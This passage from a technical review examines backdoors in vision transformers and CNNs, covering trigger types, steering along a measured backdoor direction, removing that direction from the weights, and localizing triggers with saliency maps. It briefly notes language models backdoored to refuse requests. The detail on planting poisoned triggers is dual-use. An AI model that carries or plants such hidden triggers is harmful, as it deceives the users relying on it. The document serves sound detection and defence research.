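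The models cover seven attacks, including BadNets, the blended picture and WaNet. Of the other four, TrojanNN pastes a fixed patch, SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image, BPP reduces the number of colour levels, and InputAware generates a new trigger for every image.

### A direction for the trigger

The team ran a sample of training images through each model twice, once clean and once with the trigger. At every layer $\ell$ they averaged the difference between the triggered activations $x_t^{\ell}$ and the clean activations $x^{\ell}$ over the $n$ images:

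$$r^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(x_t^{\ell} - x^{\ell}\right)$$

The vector $r^{\ell}$ is the backdoor direction at that layer. One version covers only the class token and has 768 numbers. The other joins all 197 tokens end to end, so it has 151,296 numbers and a separate shift for every position in the image.

Averaging keeps the part of the trigger's effect that is the same in every image and cancels much of the rest. If the trigger shifts one image's activations by $\delta_x$, subtracting the direction $r^{\ell}$ leaves $x^{\ell} + (\delta_x - r^{\ell})$. This equals the clean activations $x^{\ell}$ for every image only if the trigger shifts all images' activations in the same way.

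Karayalçin and colleagues used steering to test the direction. They added it to the activations of clean images and measured the percentage that the model then assigned to the attacker's class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and measured the percentage that returned to their correct class. For each model, they picked the layer where the sum of the two percentages rose most over the previous layer, which may not be the layer where steering worked best. They didn't tune the steering strength.

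A third test changes the model itself. Each matrix $W$ that writes into the tokens is replaced by

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Multiplying by $\hat r^{\top}$ gives $\hat r^{\top} W' = 0$, so the output of the new matrix has no component along $\hat r$, whatever the input. The team applied this to the patch embedding and to the output matrices of every attention step and MLP.

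### Steering and removal in 33 models

In 33 of the models, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time before any intervention. Their averages were:

| | No intervention | Steering the class token | Steering all tokens | Direction removed from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images assigned to the attacker's class | – | 67.6% | 93.7% | – |
| Triggered images assigned to the attacker's class | 97.7% | – | – | 6.7% |
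| Triggered images classified correctly | 2.1% | 21.3% | 53.8% | 64.7% |
| Clean accuracy | 82.8% | – | – | 82.0% |

For a fixed trigger, steering all tokens in an early layer is nearly the same as adding the trigger to the image. Before the first attention step, each patch token is a linear function of its pixels. If the trigger is a picture $k$ blended into the image with strength $\alpha$, the average shift corresponds to a pixel change of $\alpha(k - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average image. Adding this to a clean image $x$ gives $x + \alpha(k-\bar x)$, which is nearly the blended image, so a high success rate is unsurprising.

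Adding a fixed vector to the class token in one layer produced the attacker's class in 67.6% of cases, although none of the patches contained a trigger. This result is more informative because the class token has no pixels of its own. When the image did contain a trigger, subtracting the vector from the class token was much less effective, probably because the patch tokens still held the trigger information and later layers could pass it to the class token again.

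Removing the direction from the weights failed for only one combination, the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. In a model with 5% poisoned data, the attack success rate fell only to 53.9%, from 99.5%. For every other attack it fell below 5%, so these blended models account for most of the 6.7% average. The table omits the BadNets models on CIFAR-100 because their attack success rates were below 90% before removal, but removal worked on them too. With 5% poisoned data, the rate fell from 78.7% to zero, and the model classified 80.7% of triggered images correctly, almost the same share as for clean images.

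The removal can stop a model from recognizing the attacker's class with little effect on clean accuracy, because that class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images. A TrojanNN model with 5% poisoned data recognized 90% of clean images of that class before the removal and none afterwards. A model that never outputs the attacker's class has an attack success rate of zero by default. In the WaNet model with the same share of poisoned data, recognition of the class fell from 75% to 14%.

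Other models still recognized the attacker's class. In a TrojanNN model for Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoned data, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 0.8%, while recognition of the attacker's class fell only from 92% to 88%. Cases like this are the best evidence that a model can represent the trigger separately from the class it leads to.

The loss of the class probably comes from how the team measured the direction. The model assigns most triggered images to the attacker's class, so in late layers the average difference mixes the trigger with ordinary evidence for that class. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes the same problem in language models backdoored to refuse requests. There the difference largely measured refusal, and in Qwen the backdoor direction had an overlap of 0.73 with general refusal directions. The researchers therefore placed the same response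 after the triggered and untriggered prompts, so that only the trigger differed. In a ViT, one could average only over triggered images that the model still classifies correctly. The weaker attacks would leave many such images.

All of these methods require the trigger, which a user with an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Karayalçin and colleagues state this limit and do not offer the weight edit as a defence. Related methods also need the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes a direction in nearly the same way and describes it as specific to one model and one trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) instead subtracts a change in weights. With known triggers, this removed about 99% of the backdoor from CLIP models while keeping 96% of their clean accuracy.

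### When the class token picks up the trigger

Steering the class token in the first few layers has almost no effect. The share of clean images that steering sends to the attacker's class then rises sharply, typically within two or three layers. Karayalçin and colleagues interpret this rise as the point where the direction begins to represent the trigger in the class token. For SSBA, the rise began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two image sets, and the poisoning rate made little difference.

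The rise came earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed patches and the blended picture. With the fixed triggers, steering all tokens worked in the earliest layers but steering only the class token did not, so the trigger information was still in the patch tokens.

The layer where steering starts to work is best treated as the latest layer at which trigger information could first reach the class token. The information may arrive earlier in a form that varies between images, which averaging would cancel, or in a form that later layers don't yet use.

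A second experiment supports the order. The team searched for tiny pixel changes, at most 8 levels out of 255, that would make a model change its answer on a triggered image. They then compared the resulting change in the class token with the backdoor direction. A cosine similarity of −1 means that the pixel changes moved the class token exactly opposite to the trigger's effect. For CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoned data, the averages over images that returned to their original class were:

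| Trigger | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.85 |
| TrojanNN patch | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.81 |
| Blended picture | −0.21 | −0.64 | −0.94 | −0.96 |
| BPP | −0.56 | −0.87 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| SSBA | −0.64 | −0.88 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| WaNet | −0.73 | −0.83 | −0.82 | −0.78 |

The class token shows little reversal of the trigger's effect until layer 9 or 10 for the BadNets patch, but strong reversal by layer 6 for WaNet. The table omits the first few layers, whose values are harder to interpret. Some are large, but similar values appear when the search starts from clean images, which contain no trigger.

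Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to detect. A warp or a loss of colour levels leaves a slight trace that the model can detect in each patch separately. To detect a fixed trigger, the model has to take position into account, since each part of a blended picture looks different. This explanation fits the blended picture better than the small BadNets patch. That patch covers few tokens, so the model has little to combine, yet it is the last trigger to show up in the class token.

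The number of patches that carry the signal may matter too. Suppose a subtle trigger adds the same vector $u$ to the value vectors of all 196 patches. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all 197 tokens then passes $\frac{196}{197}u$ to the class token, almost the whole signal. If only one patch carries $u$, the same head passes on $\frac{1}{197}u$. A small patch trigger therefore needs a head that attends to it selectively, or a value vector long enough to make up for a low attention weight. If such selective heads occur mainly in late layers, the trigger's signal would reach the class token late. He et al. found the heads affected by patch triggers in CLIP's last layer, which is consistent with this explanation, but the steering results don't test it.

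The blended picture covers every patch, yet it also reaches the class token late, so late arrival alone does not indicate that attention is concentrated.

The weights show a similar split. For each class, Karayalçin and colleagues measured how strongly the output matrices of the first layers align with the final classifier's vector for that class. An unusually high score for one class suggests a backdoor. The check needs no images or knowledge of the trigger and takes about a minute. It detected WaNet and BPP easily and SSBA sometimes, but failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. In the WaNet and BPP models, the early layers seem to write evidence for the attacker's class almost directly.

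### DeiT and Swin

To test whether the order depends on ViT-Base, the team fine-tuned a DeiT-S and a Swin-S on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoned data, for 5 epochs with BadNets and 20 with WaNet. For BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, while steering the class token worked only in the last few. For WaNet, steering all tokens began to work a few layers in, and steering the class token began to work around the middle of the network.

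Swin has no class token. It classifies an image from the average of its final patch tokens, so Karayalçin and colleagues averaged the direction over all tokens instead of using the class-token version. The Swin result therefore measures when the trigger has a usable effect on the average token, not when it reaches a particular one. It suggests that patches and warps also differ in timing in a network without a class token, but only the DeiT-S experiment repeats the original measurement. The check is limited to two attacks and one image set.

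### From the direction back to attention

Attention is the only route from the patches to the class token, so some attention heads must have carried the trigger's information there before the point where steering the class token began to work. However, Karayalçin and colleagues did not measure attention weights, so their results don't identify the heads or show how much of the class token's attention went to the trigger. The weight edit doesn't isolate attention either, because it also removes the direction from the patch embedding and the MLPs, which makes it less specific than switching off individual heads.

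One could combine the two kinds of measurement by calculating how much each patch adds along the backdoor direction. For patch $j$ and head $h$, the amount is

$$g_j^{(h)} = A_{0j}^{(h)}\;\hat r^{\top} W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}$$

where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head, and $A$ and $v$ are the attention weights and value vectors as before. A patch with a low weight can add more than one that is far brighter on an attention map, if its projection onto the direction is large enough. In language models, Yu and colleagues did connect heads to a direction, by building a vector that controls the backdoor from the heads they had ranked.

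How often attention weights mislead depends on the tokens. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* found that in BERT the length of the vectors, after the value and output matrices, typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. For most words there was almost no correlation between attention weight and vector length (−0.06), so the weight was a reasonable guide to how much a word contributed. For separators the correlation was −0.69, so those with high weights tended to have short vectors. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports the opposite mismatch, in which tokens that receive little attention can have very long value vectors. Neither study looked at triggers, and a patch that training has tied to one class may not behave like an ordinary word.

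A direct test would change the attention weights and leave the trigger in the image. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, did this with LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. The attack had changed only the adapter that passes image features to the language model. They mixed the output tokens' attention weights on the image with an even distribution:

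$$A'_j = (1-\lambda)A_j + \lambda \bar A$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average weight on an image token. At $\lambda = 1$, every image token received the same weight and the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger's pixels were intact. Altering the pixels had barely reduced the attack success rate.

This backdoor therefore needed uneven attention. But evening out the weights also removes the selectivity the model needs for ordinary questions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of attention to the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues suppressed only the image tokens with attention spikes, the backdoor disappeared and the normal content of the answers survived. This test is more specific, but it also blocks the information in those tokens, much as covering the trigger would. The attention here is also a language model's attention to image tokens, which may work differently from that of a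 ViT's class token.

A cleaner version for ViTs would run a triggered image through the model using the attention weights from the same image without the trigger. The trigger's value vectors would remain, but the trigger could no longer draw extra attention. If the attack still succeeded, it would not need concentrated attention. The change in attention would be part of the cause of the attack's success if the attack failed under this test. Researchers could run the test on the public models that Karayalçin and colleagues used, with both patch and whole-image triggers.

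## How trigger detection differs in convolutional networks

A CNN has no class token or attention weights, but it can learn the same patch triggers as a ViT. Subramanya and colleagues concluded from their maps that the trigger is visible in transformers but not in CNNs. However, earlier studies of backdoored CNNs had easily found triggers on saliency maps. The two architectures route a trigger's signal differently, but the studies probably disagree more because of how the researchers planted their backdoors.

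### From a local filter to a class score

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. At position $u$, filter $k$ gives the response

$$F^k_u = \max\Big(0,\ b^k + \sum_{\delta} w^k_\delta \cdot x_{u+\delta}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ runs over a small neighbourhood, often 3 by 3 positions, and $x$ is the layer's input. The weights $w^k_\delta$ are the same at every position and for every image. A filter that matches an edge or colour of the trigger therefore responds to it anywhere, and the rest of the image has no influence on that response.

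Each later layer combines neighbouring responses, so its units depend on a larger part of the image, called their receptive field. In the standard ResNet50, the receptive field is 11 by 11 pixels after the opening layers and 35 by 35 after the first of four main stages, large enough to cover a whole 30-pixel trigger. By the last stage it is wider than a 224-pixel image, although the pixels near its centre usually affect the response most.

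The last stage leaves a 7 by 7 grid. ResNet50 averages the 49 cells, a step called pooling, and a linear classifier reads the result:

$$y_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{u=1}^{49} w_c\cdot F_u$$

Average pooling gives each cell of the final 7 × 7 grid a weight of 1/49, or about 2%, whatever the image shows. If a trigger raises the evidence for the attacker's class by $s$ in one cell, the class score rises by $s/49$. Training can still make the trigger decisive, because filter responses have no upper limit and a trigger can change many cells. VGG16 instead uses dense layers with separate weights for each position, so it can also learn that a pattern matters in only one corner.

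Like a convolutional network, a ViT starts by detecting local patterns. It maps pixels to patch tokens with a convolution whose 16-pixel filters move in steps of 16 pixels. The two differ in how they then route information across the image. In a ViT, the class token can give a patch 0.5% of its attention in one image and 90% in the next, and it can attend to a patch anywhere in the image in a single step. This is possible from the first layer, although the BadNets patches in the study by Karayalçin and colleagues clearly affected the class token only in late layers.

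### Adversarial patches on matched networks

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared convolutional networks and vision transformers without backdoors. They trained two ResNets with the same settings as two DeiT models, and the paired models had similar accuracy, such as 79.9% on ImageNet for DeiT-small and 78.8% for ResNet50. The shared settings matter because training details alone can change how often a patch succeeds. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial patch fooled a ResNet18 with weight standardization on 51.3% of images, and adding group normalization raised this to 71.1%.

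The attack replaced one 16-pixel patch, aligned with DeiT's grid, and adjusted its pixels over 10,000 steps to make the model misclassify that particular image. It fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. To see whether the patch stood out, Gu, Tresp and Qin computed the gradient of the predicted class with respect to every pixel. This method works the same way on both architectures, so it avoids the mismatch between Grad-CAM and rollout. For the class that the model wrongly chose, the results were:

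| | Expected if position made no difference | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total gradient inside a 16-pixel patch | 0.51% | 0.55% | 2.21% |
| Share of the total gradient inside a 32-pixel patch | 2.04% | 2.08% | 6.31% |
| Largest gradient lies inside a 16-pixel patch | 0.51% | 0.25% | 9.63% |
| Largest gradient lies inside a 32-pixel patch | 2.04% | 0.61% | 12.53% |

The patch stands out more in DeiT-small, where it contains the largest gradient 19 times as often as chance would predict. But this happens in only 9.63% of cases, even though the attack optimized the patch to fool the model. A user who looked for the patch at the brightest pixel would nearly always look in the wrong place.

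These figures may understate the patch's influence. Each step of the attack changes the patch's pixels to increase the error, and as the error nears a maximum, the gradient inside the patch shrinks, except at pixels that have reached the limit of their range. A patch can therefore determine the prediction and still have a small gradient in either architecture.

In their analysis, Gu, Tresp and Qin take the attention weight on the attacked patch to be close to 1. Their example rollout maps do show attention moving to the patch, but neither these maps nor the gradients measure individual weights. A better test of the role of attention is their attempt to weaken it. They divided the scores inside the softmax by a temperature $T > 1$:

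$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m \exp(Z_{im}/T)}$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the original score. With 197 tokens, a patch that held 90% of a head's attention while the rest shared the remainder equally would keep only about 18% at $T = 2$. This smoothing made DeiT harder to fool and rarely reduced its accuracy on clean images, so sharp attention seems to help the attack. However, like evening out the weights in LLaVA, it affects all attention, not only attention to the patch.

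Unusual patches did not always attract DeiT's attention. When Gu, Tresp and Qin applied natural corruptions such as noise or blur to 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet50 misclassified 18.2%. In the example maps, DeiT gave less attention to corrupted patches that covered the main object, while ResNet treated them much like the others. Ignoring corrupted patches can't fully explain DeiT-small's lower error rate, though, because it also made fewer errors than ResNet50 when all 196 patches were corrupted (38.9% against 49.8%).

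MLP-Mixer and Swin help separate the features of attention that might matter. MLP-Mixer connects all patches in a single layer, as a ViT does, but its weights are the same for every image. One adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as ResNet50. Swin's weights depend on the image, but each patch attends only within a local window, and Swin was about as robust as the CNNs. The weakness to adversarial patches may therefore require both image-dependent weights and direct connections across the whole image. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the networks also differ in other ways.

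### Moving the pattern

The attack worked about equally well on DeiT wherever the patch was placed, but on ResNet it worked best near the centre of the image, even when the main object was in a corner. Gu, Tresp and Qin suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's units, which fits the way receptive fields overlap.

They also moved finished patches without optimizing them again. After a shift of 16 pixels, which aligned the pattern with the next patch on the grid, it fooled DeiT-small on about 8% of images and ResNet50 on at most 0.3%. After a shift of one pixel, it fooled DeiT-small on only about 0.3%. Alignment matters, but 8% is far below the original 61.5%, so moving the pattern doesn't simply move attention with it.

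Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found in *PASTA* that the position of a backdoor trigger mattered far more in a small CNN than in a ViT. They trained each model with the trigger in one position and tested it in all the others. In the CNN, trained on CIFAR-10, the attack worked only at the original position, and its average success over 900 positions was about 10%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that ignored the trigger would also score about 10% if the test included images of the attacker's class. In the ViT, trained on ImageNet, a trigger that replaced the central patch during training succeeded on an average of 99.3% of images over all 196 positions, and a fainter trigger added to the pixels succeeded on 79.8%.

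The small CNN ends in two dense layers, which normally give each position its own weights. Its failure when the trigger moves may therefore come from these layers rather than from the filters, which respond to the pattern anywhere. Liu and colleagues report that more advanced CNNs on larger images also tolerated very little movement, but those networks, too, were trained with the trigger in only one place.

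Attention allows a ViT to recognize a trigger anywhere in an image, but training with the trigger in a single position doesn't ensure that it will. When the faint trigger was in the top-left corner during training, it worked well only in the same row and column, so the model had evidently learned something about its position. In a later experiment by Liu and colleagues, a 16-pixel BadNets trigger succeeded on 99.9% of ImageNet images at its original position but on an average of only 1.2% across all patches.

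### A ViT without self-attention

Comparing a ViT with a ResNet changes many things at once. Subramanya and colleagues therefore took a ViT-Small and replaced only its self-attention with the layer that mixes patches in ResMLP. Leaving out normalization, this layer computes

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where the matrix $M$ is the same for every image once training is over. A patch can then have a large effect on another because of its position or its content, but it can't increase its own weight. Subramanya and colleagues trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet before planting the backdoors. The full ResMLP has no self-attention either, which makes it a useful third comparison:

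| | ViT-Small | ViT-Small without self-attention | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, attack success | 69.0% | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| Hidden trigger, attack success | 56.2% | 37.4% | 23.2% |
| WaNet, attack success | 27.4% | 20.4% | 27.8% |
| Average attack success | 50.86% | 37.40% | 26.00% |
| Clean accuracy, before poisoning | 78.19% | 72.65% | 74.78% |

The swap lowered the average attack success rate by 13.5 points. This is some of the best evidence that self-attention makes backdoors easier to plant, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that fixed weights make it hard for a few trigger tokens to dominate the others.

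However, WaNet's success rate also fell by about a quarter, although its warp affects every patch. The rate fell by about a fifth for BadNets and a third for the hidden trigger. Removing attention therefore also helps against triggers that could not capture it. Part of the effect may come from generally weaker features, since clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

Design choices other than self-attention matter at least as much. Neither ResMLP nor the modified ViT has self-attention, yet BadNets' success rate is 27.4 points lower on ResMLP, a difference almost twice the effect of the swap. ResMLP also has higher clean accuracy, so weaker features alone can't explain its resistance. BadNets still succeeded on more than half of the images in the modified ViT, so a backdoor doesn't need self-attention.

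The experiment measures how often attacks succeed, not where a map would place the trigger. Rollout needs attention weights, which the modified network lacks, and Subramanya and colleagues knew of no reliable map for this kind of architecture. The swap therefore can't show whether self-attention makes triggers visible.

### Triggers that Grad-CAM does find

Researchers used saliency maps to find triggers in CNNs before ViTs existed. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) used Grad-CAM to cut out the region that most supported the predicted class, then pasted it onto 100 clean images and counted how many switched to that class. A trigger should switch many more of them than an ordinary object would.

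On a backdoored VGG-16 for face recognition, the trigger changed the prediction on 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 365 of these, or 99.2%. On a Faster R-CNN that detects road signs, it caught 85.0% of the successful attacks. Chou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to this network's coarser heatmaps. SentiNet also caught 98.5% of successful adversarial patches on a VGG-16 without a backdoor. Those patches covered about a quarter of the image and worked on many images. The patches of Gu, Tresp and Qin covered half a percent of the image and targeted one image each, which may explain why they barely showed on a ResNet's gradient map.

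*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removed the region that Grad-CAM highlighted and filled the gap with a generated background. In four backdoored CNNs, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0 and 0.25%. The rate fell to 0.12% in a ResNet18 that classified Belgian traffic signs, where the trigger was a 32-pixel sticker on a 224-pixel image. Subramanya and colleagues also tested a ResNet18 with a trigger of similar size, but their maps almost never found the trigger.

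Neither system needs precise localization. SentiNet keeps everything above 15% of the map's maximum, and Februus removes as much as it can without lowering accuracy on clean images by two percentage points or more. A region much larger than the trigger can satisfy both. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, measured the overlap itself, on ImageNet models with visible triggers. They computed maps for images that the trigger had caused the model to misclassify and drew a box around the highlighted area. They then replaced the contents of the box with the original pixels and checked whether the correct class returned. For grey squares and Grad-CAM, each cell gives the IoU and the percentage of images restored:

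| Network and trigger position | 20-pixel trigger | 40-pixel trigger | 60-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, corner | 0.16 / 100% | 0.59 / 100% | 0.74 / 92% |
| ResNet50, random | 0.17 / 97% | 0.63 / 91% | 0.40 / 47% |
| VGG16, corner | 0.26 / 63% | 0.17 / 13% | 0.22 / 24% |
| VGG16, random | 0.23 / 51% | 0.42 / 58% | 0.23 / 22% |
| AlexNet, corner | 0.35 / 49% | 0.40 / 63% | 0.18 / 57% |
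| AlexNet, random | 0.02 / 44% | 0.26 / 61% | 0.15 / 40% |

The average IoU for ResNet50 is 0.45, close to the 0.47 that Subramanya and colleagues found for ViT-Base, although the two studies draw their boxes differently. A map with a low IoU can still be useful. If a box contains a whole 20-pixel trigger and has an IoU of 0.16, it measures about 50 by 50 pixels. A box that large scores poorly but still covers enough to remove the trigger, which would explain the 100% in the first row.

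Grad-CAM works better on ResNet50 because the network averages its last grid. The gradient of a class score is then the same in all 49 cells, so Grad-CAM loses no information when it averages the gradients. The map shows each cell's exact contribution to the score, with negative contributions set to zero. In VGG16 and AlexNet, the dense layers make gradients depend on position, and averaging can hide a feature that matters only in one corner. Lin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often highlighted only a small area inside the trigger in these two networks.

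Other kinds of map gave quite different results on the same models. For the 20-pixel corner trigger on ResNet50, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer gradient map, reached an IoU of 0.62, compared with 0.16 for plain Grad-CAM. For the 60-pixel trigger, Guided Grad-CAM fell to 0.29, while plain Grad-CAM reached 0.74. No method was best in every case, and six of the seven failed to highlight complete triggers consistently. Maps of CNNs therefore often reveal visible triggers, but they don't do so reliably.

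Two of these studies also tried to hide a trigger from Grad-CAM. Chou and colleagues found that changing an adversarial patch to make its heatmap fainter also made the attack less successful. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe penalized bright maps while training the backdoored ResNet18, and the model's average confidence fell below 20%. But in a ResNet the contributions on the map add up to at least the class score minus its constant term, so a penalty strong enough to darken the whole map must also lower the score. Doan and colleagues saw similar trends when they forced the map away from the trigger instead, which is better evidence that a strong trigger is hard to hide.

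### Why the hidden trigger stayed off the map

ResNet50 had the highest average IoU of the three CNNs that Lin and colleagues tested, but the lowest (0.039) of all the models that Subramanya and colleagues tested. The architecture alone can't explain both results.

The coarseness of the 7 by 7 map does not fully explain the low score either. If Grad-CAM always picked the cell containing the centre of a 30-pixel trigger, and the box were centred on that cell, the error would be at most 16 pixels in each direction and the average IoU would be about 0.38. With ResNet50's attack success rate of 34.8%, the overall average would still be 0.13 even if every failed attack scored zero, which is more than three times the actual figure. In most cases the map must have peaked somewhere else.

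To find out whether Grad-CAM was at fault, Subramanya and colleagues tried two other methods on ResNet18. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the image and weights it by the class score that results. FullGrad combines gradients from many layers, so it depends less on the coarse final grid. They covered the region that each map highlighted and measured the attack success rate again:

| Map | Before covering | After covering |
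|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 41.80% | 42.60% |
| Score-CAM | 41.80% | 42.18% |
| FullGrad | 41.80% | 43.20% |

None of the three alternatives to Grad-CAM helped. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that the architecture, not the choice of map, prevents CNNs from locating the trigger. Their check does make it unlikely that a peculiarity of Grad-CAM explains the failure. But they tested one network, with the same type of hidden trigger and a frozen backbone, so the result can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the attack. They also measured attack success, not IoU, and didn't try a method that could run unchanged on both ResNet18 and a ViT, such as covering one part of the image at a time.

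A more specific feature of the hidden trigger attack could explain why the main object was brighter than the trigger on the ResNet50 map. The attack's poisoned images imitate the features of the source object as well as those of the trigger. If the attacker wants unicycles to be classified as partridges, the last layer learns to classify the features of "unicycle with trigger" as "partridge". Parts of the unicycle can then count as evidence for "partridge", and a map for that class may correctly highlight them.

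What changes the prediction is the difference between two class scores. For ResNet50, the contribution of cell $u$ to that difference is

$$\frac{1}{49}\,(w_t - w_s)\cdot F_u$$

where $t$ is the attacker's class and $s$ the original one. Features that support both classes equally cancel out, but a Grad-CAM map for the attacker's class alone still shows them. SentiNet partly corrects for this by subtracting the maps of other likely classes. In an example with a face, the first map covered both the face and the trigger, and the subtraction left mainly the trigger. The same correction might reveal some of the hidden triggers in ResNet50.

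The strength of the backdoor also matters. The triggers in *Februus* worked on every image, whereas the hidden trigger moved only about a third of source images to the attacker's class in ResNet50, with rates from 6 to 60% across the ten pairs. Within each pair, the model and the trigger pattern were the same for all test images. Whether an image switched class must therefore have depended partly on its content or on where the trigger fell, so a faithful map should highlight more than the trigger.

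Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, raise the related objection that the study by Lin and colleagues did not guarantee that the trigger alone caused each change of class. Their benchmark uses backdoors that succeed on up to 100% of images. It replaces the pixels that an attribution method highlights with the originals, then checks whether the score for the attacker's class falls and the score for the true class recovers. Checking both is useful because damage to an image can lower the attacker's score without restoring the correct answer.

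Freezing the backbone probably makes the problem worse for CNNs. When the whole network trains on visible triggers, its filters can learn to respond strongly to the pattern, and the response appears on the map at the trigger's position. A frozen ResNet has only the filters it learned from ordinary photographs, and pooling then gives each cell the same small weight. A frozen ViT is limited in the same way, but its attention can already give more weight to a conspicuous patch. This would explain why the hidden trigger was more successful and easier to locate in ViT-Base than in ResNet50.

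Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that maps had worked on CNNs with visible BadNets triggers. They also planted such triggers in their own frozen networks, with a success rate of 52.4% on ResNet50, but tested localization only for the hidden trigger. Measuring IoU for the BadNets models would show how much of the failure comes from hiding the trigger. If ResNet50 still scored close to zero, the frozen backbone would be the likelier cause, and training the whole network on the same poisoned images could confirm this.

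## Covering the region that the map highlights

A user who trusts a map to find the trigger can cover its brightest region and classify the image again, without retraining the model. Subramanya and colleagues tested this on the six models whose maps they had compared. The user can't tell in advance which images contain a trigger, so every image goes through the same steps:

1. Classify the image $x$ and note the predicted class $c$.
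2. Compute the map $M^c$ for that class, by the same method as in the IoU measurements.
3. Slide a square window of $b$ by $b$ pixels over the map and add up the values inside it at each position.
4. Paint the image black where the window's total is highest.
5. Classify the covered image and use the new answer.

If $B_b(u)$ is the window at position $u$ and $m_u$ is a mask that equals 1 inside it, steps 3 and 4 are

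$$u^* = \arg\max_u \sum_{v \in B_b(u)} M^c_v, \qquad x' = x \odot (1 - m_{u^*})$$

Adding up the values in a whole window favours a bright area over a single bright pixel. In the main experiments $b$ is 30, the width of the trigger, so the square covers 1.8% of the image.

### Results on the hidden trigger

Covering stopped most of the successful attacks on the three models with attention, but few or none on the CNNs:

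| Model | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.04% → 76.94% |
| CaiT | 81.6% → 31.0% | 81.72% → 74.20% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.26% → 76.00% |
| VGG16 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.59% → 58.95% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.67% → 55.37% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.94% → 63.53% |

Subramanya and colleagues didn't test a randomly placed square against this trigger, but two 30-pixel squares at random positions touch only about 8% of the time. If every touch disabled the trigger and covering other areas had no effect, random squares would lower the rate on ViT-Base by about 5 points. Covering the region the map highlights lowered it by 45 points, so the map clearly helped.

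On ResNet50, covering the highlighted region made the attack slightly more successful, and the results for single pairs of classes suggest why. When the attacker wanted mountain bikes classified as iPods, covering raised the success rate from 42% to 62%, while accuracy on clean mountain bikes fell from 74% to 38%. Apparently the square tended to hide the bike and leave the trigger visible. The same can happen in a model with attention when the attack fails at first, because the map then highlights evidence for the true class and the square covers it. On PatchConv, covering raised the success rate for hot dogs classified as toyshops from 18% to 36%.

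The loss of clean accuracy also differs widely. Covering the same small square lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points for the CNNs and by only 2 for ViT-Base. ViT-Base may cope better with a missing area, or its maps of clean images may peak in places that matter less, such as background sinks. Covering a random square on clean images would help separate these explanations. For CaiT, Subramanya and colleagues gave higher starting values in the 2022 version (85.3% accuracy and 83.9% attack success) but identical values after covering. Its loss of clean accuracy is therefore either 7.5 or 11.1 points, depending on which starting value belongs to the covered model.

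A defence should also restore the right answer. Subramanya and colleagues report in their supplement that ViT-Base classified 21.4% of triggered images correctly before the highlighted region was covered and 66.0% afterwards. The share assigned to a class that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target hardly changed (17.2% before and 17.6% after), so the fall in attack success was matched almost entirely by a rise in correct answers. After covering, the model classified 73.2% of clean images from the same classes correctly. On triggered images, covering raised accuracy from 5.8% to 56.8% for CaiT and from 44.8% to 67.0% for PatchConv.

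These averages hide large differences between pairs. On ViT-Base, the remaining attack success ranged from 6% to 30%:

| Source class → attacker's class | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on clean source images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Electric locomotive → tiger beetle | 84% → 6% | 88% → 92% |
| Slot machine → Australian terrier | 56% → 6% | 92% → 92% |
| Unicycle → partridge | 70% → 14% | 92% → 70% |
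| Lighter → bee | 58% → 28% | 66% → 70% |
| Mountain bike → iPod | 68% → 30% | 78% → 66% |

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each image counts for 2 points and small differences mean little. But the 22-point drop on clean unicycle images amounts to 11 images, far more than the average drop on clean images. Stronger attacks were not always harder to stop. The locomotive attack had the highest success rate of the ten pairs before covering and tied for the lowest afterwards.

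### Guessing the trigger's size

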